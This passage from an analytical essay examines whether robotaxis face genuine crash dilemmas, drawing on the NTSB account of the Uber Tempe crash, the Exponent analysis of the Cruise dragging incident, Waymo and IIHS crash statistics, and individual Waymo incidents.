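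Finally, the software dates from February 2021, and Waymo has since deployed newer versions. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, which the engineering society SAE published in April 2026, reports the same results for the same 16 conflicts, so it does not show how newer software would perform.

### Newer reconstruction studies

Research from outside Waymo covers other types of crash. In November 2025, Hi-Drive, a European project, reported on simulations of 33 types of conflict, based on detailed crash records. It estimates that if automated cars did 30% of the driving on the roads they are designed for, motorway crashes would fall by about 18–19% and urban crashes by 22%. The project also simulated "minimal risk manoeuvres", in which a system stops the car because it can no longer drive safely, and found that these could create new types of conflict. Records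 of human crashes would not contain such conflicts, so Waymo's perfect score as initiator could not reflect them.

*Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation, uses nearly 3,000 crashes and near-crashes to identify situations that are likely to be difficult for a driving system, including hidden pedestrians, blind bends and hills, and lane changes with other vehicles nearby. It does not measure how often a particular system fails in these situations. In the four left-turn crashes that Waymo's system failed to avoid, nothing beside the road blocked the system's view, but the researchers did not know whether other traffic would have blocked it.

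In *Exploring Effects of ADS on Crash Injury Distribution*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026) re-simulated 17 investigated US crashes with an automated driver to study injuries when a crash still happens. The average risk of a chest injury fell from 17.5% to 6.4%, while the risks to the head and legs barely changed. The sample is tiny and the results varied widely between crashes, but a controller that steered into the least severe collision would still depend on estimates like these.

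Solin's thesis is the most direct test of the engineers' advice to brake. It uses 48 real crashes from a Volvo database in which a vehicle changed lanes into or in front of another car. Solin gave the other car an ideal driver who brakes at 1 g from the instant the lane change begins, which is better than any real system could do.

In 13 of the crashes, the other vehicle began fully ahead of the car, and the front of the car hit it. The ideal driver avoided all 13. In the other 35, the other vehicle was usually alongside or overlapping the car, and even perfect braking failed to prevent nine of the crashes. A more realistic braking pattern that began at the same instant failed to prevent 18.

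An automated driving model from Hi-Drive did much worse in those 35 crashes, avoiding none of the 30 that Solin scored. Solin left out cases where the model had braked before the lane change began. The model was designed to react only to vehicles ahead, so it did not respond to a car moving in from the side. Better detection would help in many of these crashes.

The nine crashes that perfect braking could not prevent would be a good place to look for strict dilemmas. The danger came from one side, so the car might have escaped by steering towards the other, where there could have been another vehicle, a cyclist or nobody. Checking for dilemmas would require simulating steering and the surrounding traffic, and Solin simulated neither.

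## Two pedestrian crashes, in Tempe and San Francisco

The Chandler simulations left out most of the surrounding traffic and assumed that the car's sensors worked normally. A real crash includes any traffic and sensor errors that were present, and an automated car records far more about it than a human driver could remember. Investigators have published unusually detailed accounts of two crashes involving automated cars. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. Neither car faced a strict dilemma, though for different reasons.

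### The last six seconds in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about 10 p.m., well away from any crossing. The road was dry and had street lights. Uber's car, a modified Volvo XC90, was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Its software was doing all the driving but was still in development, so an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

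The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took the car's data apart in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software interpreted Herzberg as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
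| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

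The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, when she was about 107 m away and the car needed only about 22 m to stop. The failure was in the perception software, which kept changing its classification of her during the more than five seconds she walked across the road and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been.

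That made the predictions wrong, because the software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross the road away from a crossing. It could have predicted such a path from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Yet Uber's operators told NTSB that they routinely met people crossing like this, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for it. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

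The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second, to give the software time to check whether the danger was real, or the operator time to take over. The car did not alert the operator when this delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber did not allow hard braking that would only make a collision less severe. Instead, the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

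Uber had also turned off the Volvo's standard emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing with that braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

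The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. NTSB names her distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one about five months earlier. It rarely checked the video from its operator-facing cameras, and it had no safety division. Automation researchers have long found that people are bad at watching for rare failures, so NTSB treats her inattention as something Uber should have expected.

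The one-second delay is the closest thing in this crash to an ethical decision. Uber introduced it because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently, which can hurt its occupants or cause the car behind to hit it. The delay reduced that danger but increased the danger to anyone who really was in the way. Uber's engineers had made this trade-off before the car set out. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

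### Whether Uber's car had a choice

For most of the 5.6 seconds, the collision was easy to avoid. Uber reran the event with its software from September 2018, which recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond.

Even 1.2 seconds before impact, it was barely too late to stop. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the point of impact. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m. Brakes take a moment to act, but with a delay of 0.2 seconds the car would have hit her at about 14 mph, if she had not already walked clear. (NTSB puts the last chance to stop at about two seconds before impact. It apparently counted back the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes, but a braking car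 covers only half the distance it would cover at a steady speed.)

Uber's software limited braking to 0.71 g and also limited how quickly braking could build up. Under those limits, the car would have hit Herzberg at 30 mph or more even without the one-second delay.

For roughly 0.4 seconds after the car was too close to stop, it could still have swerved around Herzberg. Moving about 2 m to the left would have taken it behind her, into the lane she had just left. The NTSB's timeline mentions nobody else there. If the lane was empty, the car could have taken this path without harming anyone. After those 0.4 seconds, every path the car could follow would have hit Herzberg, so there was no choice between victims.

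However, the car was going fast enough for a dilemma to arise. If a motorcyclist had been in the next lane, braking and swerving would have endangered different people during those 0.4 seconds. But the software would not have recognised that choice. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated Herzberg as a stationary object and planned to steer to her right, across the path she was walking. It dropped the plan 0.3 seconds later, when it classified her as a bicycle directly ahead.

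### How the Cruise robotaxi came to hit a pedestrian

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan to its left moved off from a traffic light that had just turned green. A woman then stepped onto the crossing at the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

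Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The detailed evidence on the crash comes from Exponent, because Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators and did not assess the safety of Cruise's cars. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre at Stanford University, warns that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted.

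The table combines Exponent's timings with two speeds that Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, read from its graphs:

| Seconds before contact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| 4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
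| 1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| 0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 m from the point of contact | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |

Exponent calculates that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian by braking only if it had commanded the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before contact. That was the moment she landed in its lane, so a system that waited until then would have had no time to weigh options. The robotaxi took about half a second to respond and slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit her. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes it as having "braked aggressively", but the hard braking came after contact.

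However, the software could have responded much earlier. It had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before contact the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it only checked whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not what would happen if they hit each other.

The pedestrian landed in the robotaxi's lane 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. Exponent concludes that the second collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the system had reacted to the first. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own braking calculation, which implies that a car that began braking at any point in those 2.1 seconds should have stopped in time.

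Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, says the problem began earlier. The robotaxi accelerated the whole time the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. Koopman argues that this conflicted with California's rule that drivers must take care, including by slowing down, when they approach someone in a crosswalk.

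The recorded speeds support this criticism. If the robotaxi had stayed at 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 13 m away when she landed. It could then have taken a second and a half to start braking and still stopped before reaching her.

Exponent also argues that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. People typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, which is longer than she was in the lane. The comparison matters when deciding how much to blame the robotaxi, but it doesn't make the crash a strict dilemma, because the robotaxi itself could have avoided the collision until the last 0.78 seconds.

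According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical" when they first analysed the crash. Koopman's shorter article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), replies that it is quite foreseeable for a vehicle to throw a pedestrian into another lane. People often dismiss trolley cases as far-fetched too, and this crash shows that an unlikely-sounding event can happen. It also gave designers a practical reason to make software predict collisions between other road users.

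### Whether the robotaxi could have swerved

A cycle lane ran to the robotaxi's right, behind flexible posts that probably would not have stopped a car. By the earlier formulas, a car travelling at 18.4 mph needs 4.3 m to stop and 5.9 m to swerve 2 m sideways. The woman landed towards the left of the lane, so a smaller swerve might have been enough, but moving even 1 m sideways takes about 4.2 m, almost the distance needed to stop. There was therefore practically no moment when the robotaxi could have swerved clear of her but could not have stopped.

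Exponent's published text does not analyze a swerve or mention whether anyone was in the cycle lane. If a cyclist had been there, braking would have been better for both the cyclist and the woman, although the video might have looked like a textbook dilemma. By the time braking could no longer prevent the collision, the car would probably have hit both of them if it had swerved.

The software also could not have compared victims. It began to lose track of the woman within a second of the Nissan hitting her, and when it braked, it had detected only that something was in the road ahead. Cruise had programmed it to assume that such an object might be a person, which was a safer rule than Uber's, but the software applied this rule too late to make much difference.

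### The second movement

The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after it hit the woman, who was then underneath it. About 0.05 seconds later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent traces this movement to two errors. Just before contact, the robotaxi's lidar could detect only one of the woman's legs, which was sticking up and out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. Cruise had programmed the robotaxi to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software tried to move further over.

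One of the side cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. The robotaxi stopped because her body resisted its movement and the software wrongly classified the resulting difference in wheel speeds as a fault. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the robotaxi was already moving by then.

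This part of the crash does not meet the first condition for a dilemma, because the robotaxi could have stayed where it was. It needed to recognise that a person might be underneath it. Exponent concludes that an alert human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

The rule about pulling over did involve a risk trade-off, however. A stationary car can block an ambulance or cause another crash, but a car that moves after an impact can injure someone under it or beside it. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen an immediate pull-over because the public and local officials had criticised its cars for blocking traffic. In its published text, Exponent says only that Cruise wanted the car to reach a "minimal risk condition" away from traffic, but the manoeuvre created a new danger.

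Koopman recommends that a car stay still after hitting a pedestrian until remote staff confirm that it is safe to move. This would sometimes delay traffic but would protect people the software has failed to locate. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that the updated version would have kept the robotaxi still.

### Why two crashes cannot give a rate

Agencies investigated both crashes because someone was badly hurt and the system's behaviour raised questions, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often dilemmas occur. If a robotaxi faced a strict dilemma, braked as its designers intended and caused only a minor injury, a second-by-second account might never be published. A dilemma that killed someone would attract far more attention, so it isn't clear whether dilemmas are more or less common among investigated crashes than among all crashes.

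Crash reports can leave out details needed to judge whether a driver faced a dilemma, as NTSB's report on Tempe does. Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In most of them, another vehicle ran into the test car. In one, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took over, steered away and hit a parked car. This sounds much more like Goodall's bridge than Herzberg's death does, but NTSB gives it one sentence and does not mention whether anyone was in the parked car.

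Two crashes are also a very small sample. Even if they had been picked at random, finding no dilemma in either would be consistent with dilemmas in as many as 78% of such crashes.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, gives a larger count. Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of these ended in a collision, and three of the collisions caused injuries. The five presumably include the October crash, which was not a strict dilemma. Even if the other four were all strict dilemmas, that would be about one for every 280 reported conflicts.

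This limit covers only dilemmas that ended with the car hitting a pedestrian. A robotaxi that hit another vehicle to spare someone on foot would not be among the five. NHTSA also does not define a conflict or give the number of miles driven, so readers cannot calculate a rate per mile from its figures.

NHTSA adds that in all five collisions the Cruise vehicle took avoiding action but was unable to avoid the pedestrian. This presumably includes the San Francisco robotaxi, which slowed by 0.5 mph after missing several earlier chances to brake, so the description may not mean that a collision was unavoidable. Checking whether the other four crashes could have been avoided would require a timeline like the one Exponent produced for the San Francisco crash.

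Companies' crash reports can also leave out essential facts. Cruise's first report to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and the company later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The full video showed the dragging, but anyone looking for dilemmas would also need the planning data. NTSB obtained and published some of that data for Tempe, including the abandoned plan to steer around Herzberg.

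## What robotaxi fleets have recorded up to 2026

The investigations in Tempe and San Francisco explain how two crashes happened, but a rate also requires a count of the miles on which nothing happened. Waymo publishes one on its safety data page. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

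| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. It calculates human crash rates from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage estimates are yearly averages.

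The 95% figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo uses police reports to decide which crashes belong in this group and marks a crash as "unknown" until it has the report, so the count could rise. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with attentive drivers too, but nobody knows how many miles attentive people drive.

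The best independent check comes from IIHS. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

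The results vary by city. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and suggests that the low San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistency about which crashes count as reportable. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, which partly attributes this to a small sample. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The 35% and 90% figures cover different kinds of crash over different periods, so they don't contradict each other, but the size of the benefit depends on which crashes are counted.

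In the CityLab article *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) argues that the question remains open and that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. For deaths alone, the question does remain open. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles for a reliable comparison.

Other fleets provide much less evidence. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that the Chinese service Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. The same article counts five injury crashes for Zoox, two for May Mobility and none for Tesla in US reports from August 2025 to mid-March 2026. Some of those cars had a safety driver on board. Teoh and colleagues note that companies other than Waymo release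 little or no mileage data, so these counts cannot be converted into crash rates.

### What companies must report, and what they need not

NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order applies if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. Under the original rules, as Teoh and colleagues describe them, companies had to report any crash involving a death, a trip to hospital, a towed vehicle, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist. They also had to report minor contact and any incident to which their vehicle had contributed. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the thresholds closer to those for police reports, so a light bump that appeared in the 2024 data might not appear today.

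California separately requires a company testing automated cars there to report within ten days any collision on a public road that causes damage, injury or death. The company writes the report itself and certifies it under penalty of perjury.

Neither rule requires companies to report near-crashes. If a robotaxi swerves around a child into the next lane and touches nobody, the public may never hear of it. Near-crashes cannot be strict dilemmas, but reports of them would show how often these cars swerve and how often somebody is close to the new path. A researcher could use those two figures to estimate how often a swerve would have caused a crash.

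One example became public only because a passenger described it on Reddit. In March 2026 a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its service area, braked and stopped diagonally across a motorway entrance. It stayed there for 45 minutes while several drivers swerved around it, but nobody crashed.

Waymo's published rates also leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records of human drivers omit vehicles that weren't touched. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge before the company had cleared that car for freeways. It stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp. An SUV driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, but its counting rule excludes the crash from its rates. The rule would also exclude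 a crash in which a robotaxi swerved to save a pedestrian and forced two other cars into each other.

Companies can also withhold information. According to Understanding AI, Tesla redacts almost everything important from its federal reports, including the description of what happened. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for a better federal monitoring system. The institute's researchers had to sort 1,692 records into 977 separate incidents, because companies send updates and two companies may report the same crash. They warn that reading descriptions one by one will become unworkable as fleets grow.

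### Most crashes begin with somebody else

Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, studied 970 California reports dated from October 2014 to March 2026. They had a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, answer 25 questions about each report and then sorted the crashes by type:

| Type of crash | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a stopped automated car from behind | 266 | 27% |
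| Other or ambiguous | 212 | 22% |
| Side-on conflict at a junction | 180 | 19% |
| Lane change or merge | 156 | 16% |
| Kerbside or parked vehicle | 116 | 12% |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 17 | 2% |
| Turn across the other's path | 14 | 1% |
| Low-speed stop or obstruction | 9 | 1% |

The companies that write these reports blame the other road user in 83% of cases and the automated car in 14%. Alam and colleagues therefore treat the blame as the companies' attribution, not as a fact about who caused the crash.

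The automated car had stopped in 472 of the 970 cases, or 49%. *Safety performance of the Waymo Rider Only*, an analysis of early driverless trips, similarly reported that 55% of all contacts involved a stationary Waymo. A stopped car usually has no alternative path in the last moment before a crash, so about half of these crashes probably fail the second condition for a strict dilemma.

It is much harder to test whether the car could have stopped or swerved, because that requires knowing its speed and lane. The automated car's speed and lane are each missing from 76% of the California reports, and the other vehicle's speed is missing from 88%. The language model also produced inconsistent accounts of how the vehicles moved in 71% of cases, because of conflicts within the reports, errors in the software that processed its answers, or unclear scenarios. The study is good evidence about broad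 types of crash, but these problems make it poor evidence about individual manoeuvres.

Waymo's own figures allow a comparison with human driving for each type of injury crash. The second column gives the number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
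| Vehicles collide at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Vehicles collide side to side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are now front-to-rear collisions. Since Waymo's cars rarely run into the back of anyone, most of these must be other drivers hitting a Waymo from behind. *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, reproduces Waymo's description of an extreme case. Early one morning in June 2026, a Waymo was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, when a fast-moving SUV crossed two lanes and hit the Waymo's rear corner. The SUV driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

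Collisions at junctions have fallen by 96%, more than any other type of collision between vehicles. Waymo does not say how many of the remaining 15 involved someone running a red light, but the register has one clear example. The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light* describes a crash in San Francisco in November 2023. A Waymo and a car beside it entered the junction on green. The fleeing car hit both, then struck two pedestrians on the pavement. The car beside the Waymo would have blocked a swerve to that side. Waymo's account omits when its software detected the fleeing car, so the time available for any choice is unknown.

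Anyone who looks for dilemmas only among pedestrian crashes could miss some, because Teoh and colleagues count a pedestrian as involved only if a vehicle touched one. If a robotaxi brakes for a pedestrian and the driver behind runs into it, they code an ordinary rear-end crash, even though braking moved risk from the pedestrian to the people behind.

Waymo's smallest improvement over human drivers is in head-on crashes. It had nine in which an airbag deployed, or one per 30 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 13 over the same mileage. That difference could easily be due to chance. Head-on crashes make up about 11% of Waymo's airbag crashes, compared with 3% for human drivers. They are the kind most like Goodall's bridge, so as automated cars prevent more of the ordinary crashes, dilemmas could become a larger share of those that remain without becoming more frequent per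 mile.

### Reading the serious crashes

A journalist for Understanding AI read Waymo's reports on 78 driverless crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, all of which caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction. In another 12, someone crashed into a moving Waymo, and in four of these an oncoming vehicle had crossed into its lane. In two, nothing hit the Waymo. The remaining four were mixed or unclear.

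An earlier review, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, covered 45 crashes from 2025. In the crash most clearly attributable to Waymo, a front wheel came off in Austin and the car scraped along the road to a stop. This mechanical failure is about the closest case in these reviews to Foot's runaway trolley, and it fits Himmelreich's point that a failure that makes a crash unavoidable may also leave the car unable to steer.

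Of the 78 crashes, at least 41 involved a Waymo that had clearly stopped, and in two more nothing touched the Waymo. If none of those 43 crashes presented a strict dilemma, at most 35 of the 78 did, which gives a first upper limit. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo drove at least 100 million miles in the period, so serious crashes involved at most about one strict dilemma per 3 million miles.

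That limit is far too high, because another 19 of the 35 were rear-end crashes. In six of these, the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. These six resemble a choice between two collisions, since the Waymo might have hit the pedestrian or vehicle if it had not slowed. But braking was clearly better, because hitting a pedestrian would nearly always be worse than being bumped from behind.

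The more promising candidates, from these reviews and elsewhere, need checking one at a time.

### A child near a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, ran between it and the large SUV in front, and entered the Waymo's lane. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet (12 m) earlier.

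Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. Waymo estimates from its model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked at 0.8 g, the human would have started braking about a quarter of a second later than the software.

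Once she appeared, the collision may have been unavoidable by braking alone. For equally hard braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. That difference is 17² − 6² = 253 for slowing from 17 to 6 mph, but 15² = 225 for stopping from 15 mph. So a car travelling at 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped just short of her. Slowing down a little beside the queue would probably have prevented the collision.

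The second condition is doubtful too. At 17 mph, moving 1 m sideways takes about 3.8 m of road even using all the tyres' grip, while stopping takes 3.7 m. The Waymo hit the girl near its right headlight when she was almost across, so moving half a metre left, which takes only about 2.7 m of road, might have cleared her. It would also have brought the car closer to the queue, and the preliminary account does not give the distance between the car and the queue.

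The people in the queue could satisfy the third condition, and there may have been others to the right, since NHTSA mentions more children and a crossing guard in the area. Waymo has not said whether its software compared paths, so it is unclear whether the fourth condition was met. The fifth fails, so this was not a strict dilemma. The car braked and hit the girl at under 6 mph, and swerving towards another child at 17 mph would have been much worse. Scraping a stopped SUV would probably have been better than hitting her, and if so, the car should have done that.

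How fast to pass a line of cars outside a school is still an ethical question, and it is the one federal investigators are examining. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car had shown appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, and what the car did after the impact. NTSB is investigating separately. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion.

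### Oncoming vehicles in Los Angeles

The closest real match to Goodall's bridge seems to be a crash in Los Angeles in September 2026. According to the description Waymo sent to NHTSA, reproduced by The Machine Record, a Waymo was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 10 p.m. An SUV coming fast the other way entered a junction, crossed three lanes and headed towards the Waymo against the traffic. The Waymo began to slow, but the two vehicles collided head-on, and the impact pushed the Waymo back into a streetlight on the kerb. The SUV driver went to hospital with what Waymo calls alleged serious injuries.

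The first condition may well hold here. The SUV came fast and kept coming, and braking could soften the impact but not prevent it. The car might have had two other paths, left into the next lane or right onto the pavement. But Waymo's description omits both vehicles' speeds, the time between the SUV's turn and the impact, and whether anyone else was nearby. Steering away could have been better for everyone if the pavement and the next lane were empty, but this could have been a strict dilemma if someone was standing by the streetlight.

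The same questions apply to a crash two months earlier. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a driver who hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and struck the front left of a Waymo carrying two riders, both of whom reported injuries. The account doesn't give speeds or mention whether the Waymo braked or steered, so only Waymo's recordings could answer these questions for either crash.

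### Two motorcyclists hit under human control

In 2018 a Waymo test car injured a motorcyclist in Mountain View, California. According to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the test driver had taken control after seeing a car on the left move abruptly towards the test car's lane. A person therefore made the manoeuvre, although the crash resembles a textbook dilemma in which avoiding one road user leads to a collision with another. If the driver had not noticed the motorcyclist, the case fails the fourth condition. Under the coding rules of Teoh and colleagues, a last-moment takeover like this would still count as automated driving, so someone searching the recent US data could find similar crashes and wrongly attribute a choice to the software.

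A collision in London late on 27 June 2026 attracted far more attention, with less reason. A Waymo pulled out of a queue on the Old Kent Road to turn right and hit an oncoming motorcycle. People shared a photograph of it online as proof that automated cars are dangerous. In a Substack post, O'Malley (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that one of its staff was driving manually at low speed. The motorcyclist stood up, walked and declined an ambulance. O'Malley understands that the car had been driving itself until it stopped in traffic, when the driver switched the software off and pulled out. If so, the collision involved no decision by an automated system. The main evidence for this is Waymo's statement, which some people who saw it doubted.

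### A dog, a thrown bicycle and a trapped foot

A few other cases involve competing risks without being strict dilemmas. In December 2025, a Waymo in Phoenix braked and moved into the right lane when a dog ran into the road, and another vehicle then hit the Waymo from behind. The case doesn't meet the third condition because a dog is not a person, but it resembles Davnall's tarpaulin example because braking hard for something in front shifts risk to whoever is behind.

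In Miami Beach in July 2026, three road users were close to a Waymo at once: a pedestrian walking along the kerb, a car pulling out opposite, and a cyclist. According to The Machine Record, which cites Waymo's report, the Waymo was already going slowly for the pedestrian and stopped for the car. The car then began a U-turn and hit the cyclist, whose bicycle flew into the front of the stationary Waymo. At a higher speed, this could easily have become a dilemma, but the Waymo had no decision left to make because it had stopped early.

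In Scottsdale in November 2025, a teenager opened the door of a Waymo moving at 35 mph and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted the car. His foot was not broken. Staying still, as Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash in San Francisco, would have protected the woman in that crash, but it kept the teenager trapped.

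### What no dilemmas in 271 million miles would prove

Suppose that, after all this checking, none of Waymo's crashes was a strict dilemma. How rare would that make them? If dilemmas occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when λ*n* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. At any higher rate the chance would be below 5%, so statisticians take 3/*n* as the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence. They call this the rule of three.

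After 200 million miles without a dilemma, the upper limit on the dilemma rate would be one per 67 million miles. That is almost the same as Goodall's 2009 rate for vehicles in fatal crashes, one per 65 million miles, so such a record could not show that dilemmas are rarer than fatal crashes. With 271.3 million miles, the limit falls to one per 90 million. In 2023, one US driver was in a fatal crash for every 56 million miles, so on the most favourable reading, Waymo's record has just become long enough to show that dilemmas are rarer than fatal crashes.

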